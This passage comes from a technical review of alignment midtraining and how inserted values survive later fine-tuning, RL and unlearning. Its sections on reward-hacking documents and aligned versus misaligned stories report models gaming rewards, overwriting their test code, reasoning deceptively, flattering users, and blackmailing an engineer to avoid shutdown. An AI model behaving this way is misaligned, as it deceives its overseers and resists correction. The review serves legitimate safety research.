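In five of the six comparisons, little or none of the lead remained. Baines and colleagues trained most of these models with a single random seed, and their controls varied by about 8 points for no apparent reason, so none of the five small leads is clearly different from zero. The largest profit model kept its whole lead, although its own rate halved. It still chose profit (46%) more often than the charter (38%), even though the paper describes the preference as reversed in both directions.

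Log-odds help show whether the conflicting examples weakened a marker or merely outweighed it. In the largest control, the conflicting examples lowered the log-odds of a charter choice by 2.4. The same drop with the marker intact would have taken the charter model from 90% to about 45%. It fell to 13%, so the marker lost influence. In the profit comparison, the control's log-odds fell by 2.5 and the marked model's by 2.6, which is what an intact marker would produce. It is unclear why this marker survived. The same model kept almost none of its lead when trained with 20 million tokens of profit documents and an earlier recipe.

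More charter documents gave little protection against the conflicting examples. After those examples, the largest model followed the charter 15% of the time with a marker dose of 20 million tokens, 13% with 190 million and 17% with 1 billion, though the smallest dose again used the earlier recipe. In the 12-billion-parameter model, raising the dose from 1 million to 50 million tokens raised the charter rate after ambiguous examples from 18% to 65%, but the rate after conflicting examples stayed between 7% and 9% at every dose. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect of the documents after ambiguous examples at any dose.

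In another version, 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. This mix removed most of the benefit of midtraining for both motives, even though it favoured neither side overall.

### When most of the later data support the marker

A small share of conflicting data does less damage if the rest of the data supports the inserted value. Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment on model spec midtraining, in which the model trains first on the documents and then on nearly 10,000 answers that follow the developer's rules. They replaced some of those answers with ones that broke the rules, then measured how often a 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved when acting as an agent.

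When none of the training answers broke the rules, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 6% of the time, compared with 44% for a model not trained on them. When 2% of the answers broke the rules, the rates were 31% and 65%, so the gap narrowed only from 38 points to 34. At 20%, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, about as often as the original model before any of this training. A second model of similar size didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the answers broke the rules.

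In the shipping experiment, 2% of the examples opposed the marker and none specifically supported it. Here, 98% still supported the rules. The balance between supporting and opposing examples probably predicts marker loss better than the share of opposing examples in the whole dataset.

Supporting examples do not always make the earlier documents more effective, however. To test this, the researchers compared the documents' effect with and without later training on the preference:

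(marked − unmarked, with later training) − (marked − unmarked, without it)

A positive result means the later training brought out something in the documents. A repeat of the experiment on cheese preferences, with six models and two underlying values, produced only seven significantly positive results out of twelve, one of them marginal. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for pro-American views.

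### Rules that the later data leave out

Later training can also weaken a marker without contradicting it. Five of the charter's seven rules decided at least some of the task examples, but the rules on the weekly limit and the number of deferrals never did. When all 8,192 examples followed the charter, the charter documents raised the use of these two rules by 34 points in the largest model, but by only 11 points (from 26% to 37%) in the 27-billion-parameter one. Both charter models learned the other five rules almost perfectly from the examples, but neither reliably applied the two that the examples omitted.

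In a 12-billion-parameter model trained on ambiguous examples, charter documents with worked examples raised the charter rate from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. A marker taught by description alone may therefore start weaker, even with the same number of tokens.

The Python 4 experiment measured omitted rules both before and after the task training. This fictional programming language has some odd conventions, such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. Baines and colleagues taught models eight of its rules through documents, gave them general instruction training, then fine-tuned them on 256 or 1,024 examples, nine tenths of which were programs that used only four of the rules. The other four rules were:

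- multiplying nested lists with the @ sign
- using a negative index to leave out an element
- writing logical operators in capitals
- separating the digits of large numbers with underscores

Control models almost never used these four rules, so retention is close to the final rate divided by the initial one.

| Model size | Python 4 tokens | Use of omitted rules before task training | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples | Retention after 1,024 |
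|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% | 0.20 |
| 31 billion | 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% | 0.41 |
| 110 billion | 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 12 billion | 40 million | 39% | 41% | 8% | 0.22 |
| 31 billion | 40 million | 49% | 46% | 26% | 0.53 |
| 110 billion | 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% | 0.26 |

In the first three rows, larger models kept more, but they had also read more Python 4 documents. With 40 million tokens each, the largest model kept about as little as the smallest. Each row comes from one training run, so the middle model's higher figure may be chance.

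The programs mostly avoided code that the omitted rules applied to, instead of breaking the rules. Baines and colleagues kept only programs that produced no warnings, and lowercase logical operators and ungrouped large numbers both produce warnings. The models therefore seem to have learned to write Python 4 without the kinds of code these rules cover, and to have kept doing so on problems that called for such code.

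Later training also affected rules from the same documents differently. In the 110-billion-parameter model with the largest dose, 1,024 examples reduced the use of capitalised operators from 65% to 22%, while the use of underscores within large numbers rose from 57% to 63%. Differences like these are the reason to rotate markers between stages.

### The same tasks under reinforcement learning

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised task training with a form of GRPO. Because this required a model that could already reason, they midtrained a 26-billion-parameter base model and added the resulting weight changes to its public, instruction-trained version, a method they call grafting.

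With supervised training on ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised the charter rate by 34% according to the text, though the full table of results gives 40% for the charter model and 20% for the control. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models preferred profit. When the models reasoned before answering, the charter model's rate was moderately higher than the control's before RL, and the gap shrank slightly over 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the charter model sometimes quoted charter phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but still chose the cheapest crew.

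One possible reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives. Before any task training, the charter model chose the cheapest crew 32% of the time and the charter's crew 26% of the time. On ambiguous tasks, comparing prices earns as much reward as applying the charter, so RL could have strengthened the more common approach. Supervised training instead shows the model an answer without showing how to reach it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and its control had a smaller midtraining dose than the charter model.

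In the Python 4 experiment, by contrast, a grafted 31-billion-parameter model's use of the omitted rules rose during RL and levelled off at about 20%, while its use of the other four rules rose above 70%. The model could not write working Python 4 at first, so the researchers gave it 512 supervised examples before starting RL. Baines and colleagues suggest that the low starting rate may partly explain the rise. The reward may also have helped, because a program earned full marks only if it produced no warnings. That would favour capitalised operators and grouped digits whenever a program needed either.

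### Two studies of compassion for animals

The invented worlds make scoring easy, but they are very different from values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested a real value with 26 questions on topics such as pest control and the relocation of urban foxes. A language model judged each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives.

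In the study, the model trained on documents lost its lead over the model trained on questions and answers. Both datasets promoted compassion for animals, so neither model was a control without the marker.

| Unrelated instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
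| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The document-trained model's score fell sharply over the first 2,500 examples, then rose slightly over the next 2,500. The rest of its lead disappeared because the answer-trained model improved by 10 points, although the new training had nothing to do with animals. The two models had also received very different amounts of training, with about 5.1 million trained tokens for the documents and 0.19 million for the answers.

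In a better comparison elsewhere in the same paper, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on roughly 2,700 documents on animal welfare and a control model on similarly produced documents about urban density. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the animal welfare model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. Some of the marker therefore survived the kind of training that had apparently eliminated it. They don't give the models' scores on this test before the instruction training, so we can't calculate how much was retained.

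A follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts*, compares two kinds of later data. The researchers, led by Juliana Seawell, started from an 8-billion-parameter model midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 coding examples, using the same settings. On 30 English questions from a newer version of the animal test, the model scored 60.2% before fine-tuning, 35.7% after the helpfulness data and 65.2% after the coding data. The increase after the coding data could be chance.

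The same ordering appeared on 84 questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English. The scores were 38.6% before fine-tuning, 22.9% after fine-tuning on helpfulness data and 48.6% after fine-tuning on coding data.

Results from a broader test of moral reasoning are harder to interpret. In one evaluation with 67 English questions, the coding model led the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. On the 67 English questions in a multilingual evaluation, it led by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

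### Lost compassion or a different way of answering?

*Helpfulness Hurts* has no control in which an unmarked model is fine-tuned on the same helpfulness or coding data. The model it calls "base" is the midtrained model before fine-tuning. The drop after the helpfulness data could therefore be a loss of the marker, a general effect of the data, or both.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier study offers a rough substitute. In that study, ordinary instruction training raised an unmarked version of the same base model from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. If those scores applied here, the marked model would have kept about a third of its lead, which would have fallen from 50 points to between 16 and 19. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different versions of the test and different instruction data.

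Those scores also show that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions, since an unmarked model improved without learning anything about animals. Several details suggest that answer quality explains part of the drop after helpfulness training:

- Two of the 20 answers inspected from the helpfulness model were garbled, compared with none from the other two models. Asked about drilling that would kill microbes on one of Jupiter's moons, it replied that it was not a "space bot phycologist".
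- Some questions check that a model does not extend moral concern to things that plainly cannot feel. The helpfulness model's score on these fell from 56% to 22%, which a loss of compassion would not explain. The percentages correspond to five and two out of nine, however, so they probably rest on very few answers.
- The judge rewards answers that mention alternatives and trade-offs. Asked about wild horses damaging a farm, the helpfulness model gave brief practical advice on culling and fencing. The coding model listed several options with the benefits and difficulties of each. A habit of writing such lists would raise the score even if the model's values stayed the same.

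The researchers argue that poor helpfulness data cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO with a different helpfulness dataset also lowered the score more than GRPO with coding data did. The score fell from 60.2% to 15.4% with the helpfulness data and to 30.3% with the coding data. But the two runs used different reward models, and the large drop with coding data shows that it did not protect the marker under RL.

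This also conflicts with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier study, in which supervised training greatly reduced compassion but RL did not. Both studies used a similar reward model for helpfulness, so the type of training alone cannot account for the difference.

A developer can separate changes in style from changes in preference by running two tests on the same models. The first would ask for an open answer, as these studies did. The second would offer two equally detailed plans, one kinder to animals, and record which one the model gives a higher probability. If the open-answer score falls but the choice stays the same, the later data have mainly changed how the model writes. The developer should also train the unmarked control on the same data and run both tests on it.

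### Training on a model's own answers

Later training data may also come from the marked model itself. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (May 2026) found that when models train on their own outputs, their traits mostly persist or decay, but can grow under continual DPO.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little change from supervised training on a model's own answers. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*. Training on *y* moves the weights in the direction ∇ log *p*(*y*), the direction that makes *y* more likely. Averaged over answers sampled from the model, this is

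Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The individual pushes cancel out, so a north arm that books northern harbours 75% of the time has no systematic reason to change. A finite sample will still cause some random drift. If the developer filters the answers first, the cancellation no longer holds, and the marker will move in whatever direction the filter favours.

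DPO lacks this balance because it always favours one answer in each pair. Its loss for a pair is −ln σ(*β*Δ), where σ is the logistic function and *β* is a fixed setting. Δ measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The strength of the push is

*β*(1 − σ(*β*Δ))

The strength starts at *β*/2, when Δ is 0, and shrinks as the model learns the preference. If each new round uses the latest model as the frozen copy, Δ returns to 0 and the strength to *β*/2. A slight tendency for preferred answers to show the marker could then build up over many rounds.

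For example, suppose the north arm chooses north 75% of the time and writes two independent answers to each harbour question. Exactly one answer will choose north in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of the pairs. If the scorer rates the northern answer higher in 55% of those pairs, perhaps because northern names are shorter, each round will push the model further north. At a rate of 97%, only about 6% of pairs would differ, so the drift would slow as the rate approached 100%. The south arm would drift north too, so the developer could distinguish a biased scorer from a marker that reinforces itself. Checking the preference data once would not be enough, because every round produces new pairs.

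### Conflict, domain and amount

Of the features tested so far, conflict has the strongest evidence. The ambiguous and conflicting versions of the shipping data had the same number of examples and the same training settings, yet changing 2% of the examples removed most of the lead in five of six comparisons. To predict how much of the lead will be lost, a developer should count the later examples that oppose the marker and those that specifically support it, and ignore those that fit either preference.

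Domain similarity probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker. The Python 4 rules faded during training on other Python 4 programs that rarely, if ever, contradicted them, but there was no equally long run on unrelated material for comparison. The helpfulness and coding data differed in answer quality and style as well as domain.

The amount of later training matters when its content stays the same. Most of the Python 4 models used the omitted rules about as often after 256 examples as before, or somewhat less, and all of them used the rules much less after 1,024. But the amount of data is a poor guide to the effect when the kinds of data differ. The charter documents still strongly influenced the models' choices after 100 million tokens of general instruction training, whereas 164 examples of the task could largely override them. The general training took 48 updates, while the task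 training took 512 at ten times the peak learning rate. The task training also changed a small adapter instead of all the weights, so even the sum of learning rates gives only a rough comparison.

A marker study can test the three features separately by starting several SFT runs from the same marked checkpoint. One run might use 5,000 arithmetic examples and another 5,000 shipping examples in which the harbours are never equally good and neither direction has an advantage. A third could use the same shipping examples but replace 100 of them with bookings at the southern of two equally good harbours. The north arm, the south arm and the control would each be trained on every dataset. Comparing the first two runs would show the effect of domain, and comparing the last two would show the effect of conflict. Checkpoints after 1,250 and 2,500 examples would show the effect of the amount of training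 within each run.

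## What reinforcement learning does to a marker

An SFT dataset can contain answers that the marked model would almost never have written, like the 164 crew assignments that favoured profit. RL trains the model only on answers it writes itself, and it doesn't directly strengthen or weaken a marker that has no effect on the reward.

### What the reward can reach

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a standard formula for the best possible outcome of RL when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point:

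π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before RL, *r*(*y*) is its reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. RL doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward, and an answer that had zero probability before RL still has zero probability afterward.

Suppose RL rewards the north arm for calculating the cost of a voyage correctly, whichever harbour it picks. If its calculations are correct equally often for both harbours, it will keep choosing north 75% of the time. If they are correct 60% of the time for northern harbours and 50% for southern ones, and RL multiplies the weight of each correct answer by four, the north arm will choose north 77% of the time. Under the same conditions, a south arm would go from choosing north 25% of the time to 27%. Even with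 almost no penalty, the north arm would only approach 78%.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for all prompts. RL on arithmetic can therefore shift a model's answers about harbours, even though the reward doesn't score those answers.

GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can raise or lower a token's probability. With a common limit of 20%, a token at 75% can rise to 90%, while a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out the argument that clipping therefore amplifies whatever is already likely, even when rewards are random. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the unclipped part of the update cancels out under random rewards, so clipping alone determines whether the model's answers become more or less varied. The size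 of the effect is disputed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reviews reports that random rewards improved one family of mathematical models but helped others less consistently, and that some runs did well without clipping.

If clipping favours likely answers, it would push the north arm further north and the south arm further south. Retention would then rise even though the marker was never rewarded. The developer could do a short run with random rewards to check whether this happens in their own setup.

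The reward has little direct effect on a marker that rarely appears. If a model expresses the marker in 1% of answers, only about 8% of groups of eight contain even one example, so RL has little chance to strengthen or penalise it. Such a marker might therefore survive RL better than one that the model expresses more often and the scorer gives a low score.

Style markers are more vulnerable to RL. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pretrained on several mathematical datasets, each with its own answer format. Within the first epoch of RL, the models converged on one dataset's format and suppressed the others, as accuracy was rising fastest. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats, with similar final accuracy. A developer who had used one of the suppressed formats as a marker would have measured a very short half-life, which would have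 provided little evidence about values.

RL can produce behaviour that the model does not already show in full. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the common view that RL makes rare successes reliable, since base models often match RL-trained ones when allowed many attempts. But in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), RL assembled new strategies from short steps learned in pretraining. Models whose pretraining put too little emphasis on those steps never reliably developed the strategies. A marker could likewise leave behind pieces that affect behaviour only once RL builds on them.

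### Does RL forget less than supervised training?

Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) preserves a model's existing skills better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, an RL method. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT.

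Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and averaged the change in accuracy on the others, which included two tests of safety. These are their results for the two larger models, in percentage points:

| Model | New task | Gain with SFT | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Loss elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
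| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Step size explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

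Both teams attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, forgetting stayed as low in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison within groups produced less learning but about as little forgetting as GRPO. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or no forgetting when the researchers collected new answers from the model at the start of every epoch.

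*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that SFT can disturb earlier learning even when the answers are correct, because the model fits the style of the examples as well as their content. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the damage depends on how closely the source of the examples resembles the model being trained. With examples from a related model, SFT forgot much less, and on one difficult science test it beat RL. A developer whose SFT data come from a close relative of the marked model should therefore expect a smaller gap between SFT and RL.

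Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both SFT and RL. The size of the weight changes did not predict it consistently, which is a reason to be careful about using summed learning rates to compare the two methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new models, a measure of how far apart their output distributions are, calculated on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, models trained with SFT on answers chosen to minimize this divergence forgot even less than models trained with RL.

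Chen and colleagues report that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also dispute the broader conclusion in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier tests used tasks the models probably knew from pretraining, or too narrow a range of tasks. Standard RL caused substantial forgetting when they trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

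Their explanation matters for a marker. Divergence on new prompts says little about old behaviour unless the two kinds of prompt are similar. What limits forgetting is the divergence on the old prompts, and they prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

*B* × √(*HD*/2)

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token on the old task. For a harbour question with a one-token answer, scored 1 for north and 0 for south, a *D* of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 points. The developer has to measure *D* on harbour questions, because a small divergence on arithmetic prompts guarantees nothing about harbours.

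Values may not follow the pattern for skills. In one of the two studies of compassion for animals, RL did little damage, but in the other it did more damage than SFT. In the shipping world of Baines and colleagues, RL elicited the charter much less than SFT did, though that experiment tested whether later training would elicit the marker, not how fast it would fade.

### Documents about reward hacking

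Hu and colleagues compared how the two kinds of training affect an inserted disposition. They trained one copy of a model from Anthropic's small Haiku series on documents claiming that Claude games its reward whenever it can, and another on documents claiming that it never does. A third copy received no documents. Each copy then went through one of several kinds of post-training. RL was applied to the pretrained model without SFT first.

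In the mildest version, RL rewarded only the format of the answer. This reward was almost unrelated to the marker, and the effects of the documents remained clear after training. The pro-gaming documents increased every harmful behaviour the researchers measured, including flattery of the user's political views. The anti-gaming documents reduced both gaming and flattery. The most blatant behaviour was still very rare, as the pro-gaming model tried to overwrite the code that tested its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents.

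More realistic post-training weakened all these effects. After either SFT or RL for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, attempts to overwrite the tests fell to zero or statistically close to zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one version of RL, where deceptive reasoning occurred in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.1% without the documents. Behaviour this rare would seldom come up during RL, so the reward probably suppressed it indirectly, by changing the model's general conduct.

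The subtler effects lasted longer, and more of them survived RL than SFT. After RL, the anti-gaming model still gamed its reward less than the model trained without documents, but this difference did not remain after SFT. Neither set of documents had a significant effect on political flattery after SFT on Anthropic's production data. Like Chen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues suggest that more survives RL because it trains the model on its own answers, while SFT uses answers from outside. However, they did not match the two methods for data or amount of training. They also tested each method alone, and they expect that a full pipeline of SFT followed by RL would remove more.

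Another experiment shows why a low reading before RL can mislead. After SFT for helpfulness alone, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. Hu and colleagues then ran RL in an environment that accepted cheating solutions as well as honest ones. All the models began to cheat more, but the one trained on pro-gaming documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. The documents had an effect that SFT hid and RL brought out. *Countdown-Code* reports a similar effect with demonstrations instead of documents. When 1% of the SFT examples cheated, the habit resurfaced in later RL, which amplified it and spread it to other tasks. These experiments show how RL treats a disposition that raises the reward, as cheating does in such environments and a preference for northern harbours would not.

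### Aligned and misaligned stories

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested whether inserted dispositions survive the kind of RL that produces a reasoning model. They took a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a choice and do the right thing. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AI systems that do the wrong thing, and gave a third copy neither set. The documents, which included stories, news articles and lectures, explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

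All three copies then went through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The team left out safety training so that it would neither hide nor reinforce the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general abilities.

On multiple-choice questions like the dilemmas in the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order, with the aligned model first and the misaligned one last. The gaps were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. According to OpenAI's introduction, the harm done by the misaligned documents tended to disappear with reasoning training, but in the detailed results the gap narrowed without closing.

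The order did not hold in ordinary chat. The aligned and misaligned models scored about the same on all but two of the chat tests. The aligned model did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model without documents on every chat test. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The aligned model did best on tests for collusion with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on checking long documents.

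The aligned and misaligned copies are in effect a pair of opposite markers. In the chat results, both sets of documents seem to have improved behaviour, a shared effect that subtracting one copy's results from the other's would have hidden. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have done this by making alignment a more prominent topic, but warns that they may also have made the models better at recognising tests. A copy trained on neutral documents about AI would have helped to separate these effects from those of the extra training itself.

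OpenAI also suggests that inserting documents earlier might have a more lasting effect. Results from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026), the source of the dataset, make a large improvement doubtful. After post-training, the paper's models misbehaved 13.2% of the time when aligned documents had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training.

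### Constitution documents and harmlessness training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a more lasting effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Their main tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. None of the documents targeted these situations.

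Training on a large set of documents with many stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after general SFT. An earlier set of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. These figures come from before RL, so they show how strongly the documents can change behaviour but not how much of that change remains after RL.

For the RL comparison, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model:

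| Version | Constitution documents | SFT before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agent tasks |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

The researchers then ran RL on environments that reward harmlessness and tested the models during training on the dilemmas, on questions about the constitution and with an automated alignment assessment. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in behaving admirably.

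Only the comparison between versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents, because versions 3 and 4 also had different SFT. That comparison still lacks a copy trained on neutral documents. The larger limitation is that the RL rewarded the same general kind of behaviour as the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues chose these environments because the environments were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, which would have given version 1 a chance to catch up. The experiment fairly tests whether the documents are still useful when good RL follows, but it doesn't show what happens when RL neither rewards nor penalises the marker.

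A lead can easily persist through RL that affects every model the same way. Under the formula above, a reward for good behaviour multiplies the odds of that behaviour by the same factor in both models. Suppose one model behaves well 81% of the time and another 35%, as the blackmail rates of 19% and 65% would imply, and RL multiplies the odds by five. Those rates rise to 96% and 73%. The lead shrinks from 46 percentage points to 23 but stays the same in log-odds.

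### Why the results differ

| | Hu and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 92 or 150 million tokens, read three times | About 340 million tokens | Up to 350 million tokens in related experiments |
| Data | Claims that Claude does or does not game its reward | Stories and articles about AI systems making good or bad choices | Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about good AI systems |
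| SFT before RL | None | Reasoning tasks | General chat, or examples of good values |
| RL environments | Answer format only, or helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning questions | Harmlessness |
| Distance of tests from documents | Mostly close | Close, then increasingly far | Close for the constitution, far for the dilemmas |
| Control arm | No documents, same post-training | No documents, same post-training | No documents, same general SFT and RL |
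| Lead after RL | Weaker, but often present | Present on close tests, inconsistent on others | Maintained |

The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic's larger experiments and more distinct text than Hu and colleagues. Giving reasons doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI's documents explained the choices in them, much as the constitution documents did.

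The direction of the reward is a more plausible explanation. Harmlessness RL supports what the constitution documents teach, while a reward for correct mathematics is mostly unrelated to it. But the experiment with format rewards shows that an unrelated reward should not erase a marker by itself. OpenAI's reasoning training may have lasted much longer or changed the weights more, which could have made indirect effects larger.

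The studies may also not disagree about RL. Kutasov and colleagues' documents had a large effect on distant tests before RL began. If OpenAI's stories never had such an effect, RL had nothing to remove, and the missing lead reflects poor generalisation rather than forgetting. This reading fits OpenAI's own account, in which the effect fades with distance from the documents.

The documents differ in ways that could matter here. Anthropic had a model revise each document and score it for consistency with the constitution. Many also discuss Claude by name, so the model can connect them with the assistant it later becomes. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the scenario gave the AI another name. But a name is not essential, because training on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution also reduced misbehaviour,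 even though the stories did not target the dilemmas.

### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, a developer would have to vary the documents and the reward independently. They would train three copies of one pretrained model on equal amounts of text, the first on OpenAI's aligned stories, the second on constitution documents, and the third on neutral documents that discuss AI without describing how it behaves. The constitution documents would use the name of the assistant the model will become. All three copies would then receive the same general SFT and take the same close, chat and agent tests.

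Next, the developer would branch each copy into two RL runs of equal length, with the same learning rates. One run would reward correct answers in mathematics and coding, and the other would reward harmlessness. Repeating the tests during the six runs would distinguish the main possibilities:

| Result on the agent tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the constitution documents give a lead before RL, and it survives both rewards | The documents differ in how well they generalise |
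| Both sets give a lead before RL, but it survives only the harmlessness reward | The lead needs support from the reward |
| Both sets give a lead before RL, and both lose it under either reward | RL erodes distant effects whatever it rewards |

The same experiment could include the harbour marker. The developer would train two full sets of copies, adding northern documents to the training data for one set and southern documents for the other, for twelve RL runs in total. Neither reward favours either harbour, so the difference between the two sets would show how much RL overwrites the marker when the reward neither supports nor opposes it.

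## Removing a marker on purpose to see what remains

So far, the developer has measured how much ordinary training weakens the marker. Training a copy of the model specifically to remove the marker shows how fast it can fade, which gives a rate to compare those losses with. Suppose 200 examples written to remove the harbour preference halve the difference between the north and south arms, while ordinary SFT needs 5,000 examples at the same learning rate to do so. An ordinary example then weakens the preference about one twenty-fifth as much as a targeted one.

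Once the preference no longer shows, the developer can try to bring it back to find out whether it is gone or only unexpressed. The same tests work on a marker that disappeared by accident during SFT or RL.

### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the standard as the behaviour of a model retrained from scratch without those data. In a marker study, the control arm serves as that retrained model. Suppression aims only to stop a behaviour from appearing. It lowers expression, while successful unlearning would also lower storage. The two are easy to confuse, because content that seemed forgotten can return when an unlearned model is later trained on harmless data.

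For the harbour marker, the target is an even split, not zero northern choices. If the developer trains the north arm only on southern bookings, the model may end up choosing south more often than north. Examples that book the northern harbour half the time push the model's rate of northern choices towards 50% from either side, so the developer can train both arms and the control on the same set.

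### The relearning test

People relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they first learned it, an effect that Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trace to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. A savings score expresses the effect as the share of training saved:

savings = 1 − (examples the marked model needs) / (examples a never-marked model needs)

Suppose the developer has removed the preference and now trains a copy of each model on northern bookings until it chooses north 70% of the time. The figures are invented.

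| Model | Chooses north at the start | Examples needed to reach 70% | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm, trained on neutral harbour documents | 50% | 400 | 0 |
| North arm after removal | 53% | 240 | 0.40 |
| South arm after removal | 49% | 460 | −0.15 |
| Model that never read about the invented coast | 50% | 420 | −0.05 |

Part of the north arm's saving comes from its head start. If the control needed 60 examples to climb from 50% to 53%, it needed another 340 after that, and the saving falls to 1 − 240/340, or 0.29. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints with nearly identical accuracy before relearning. The last row of the table shows that familiarity with the harbours saves a little training by itself, so the control must have read about them too.

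*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) used a similar design with invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the correct answer, another saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All the copies then trained on other facts for 100 steps. When Zhou retaught the correct answers, the copies that had learned them before improved fastest, needing about 18% fewer updates than the model needed for facts it had never seen. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the result.

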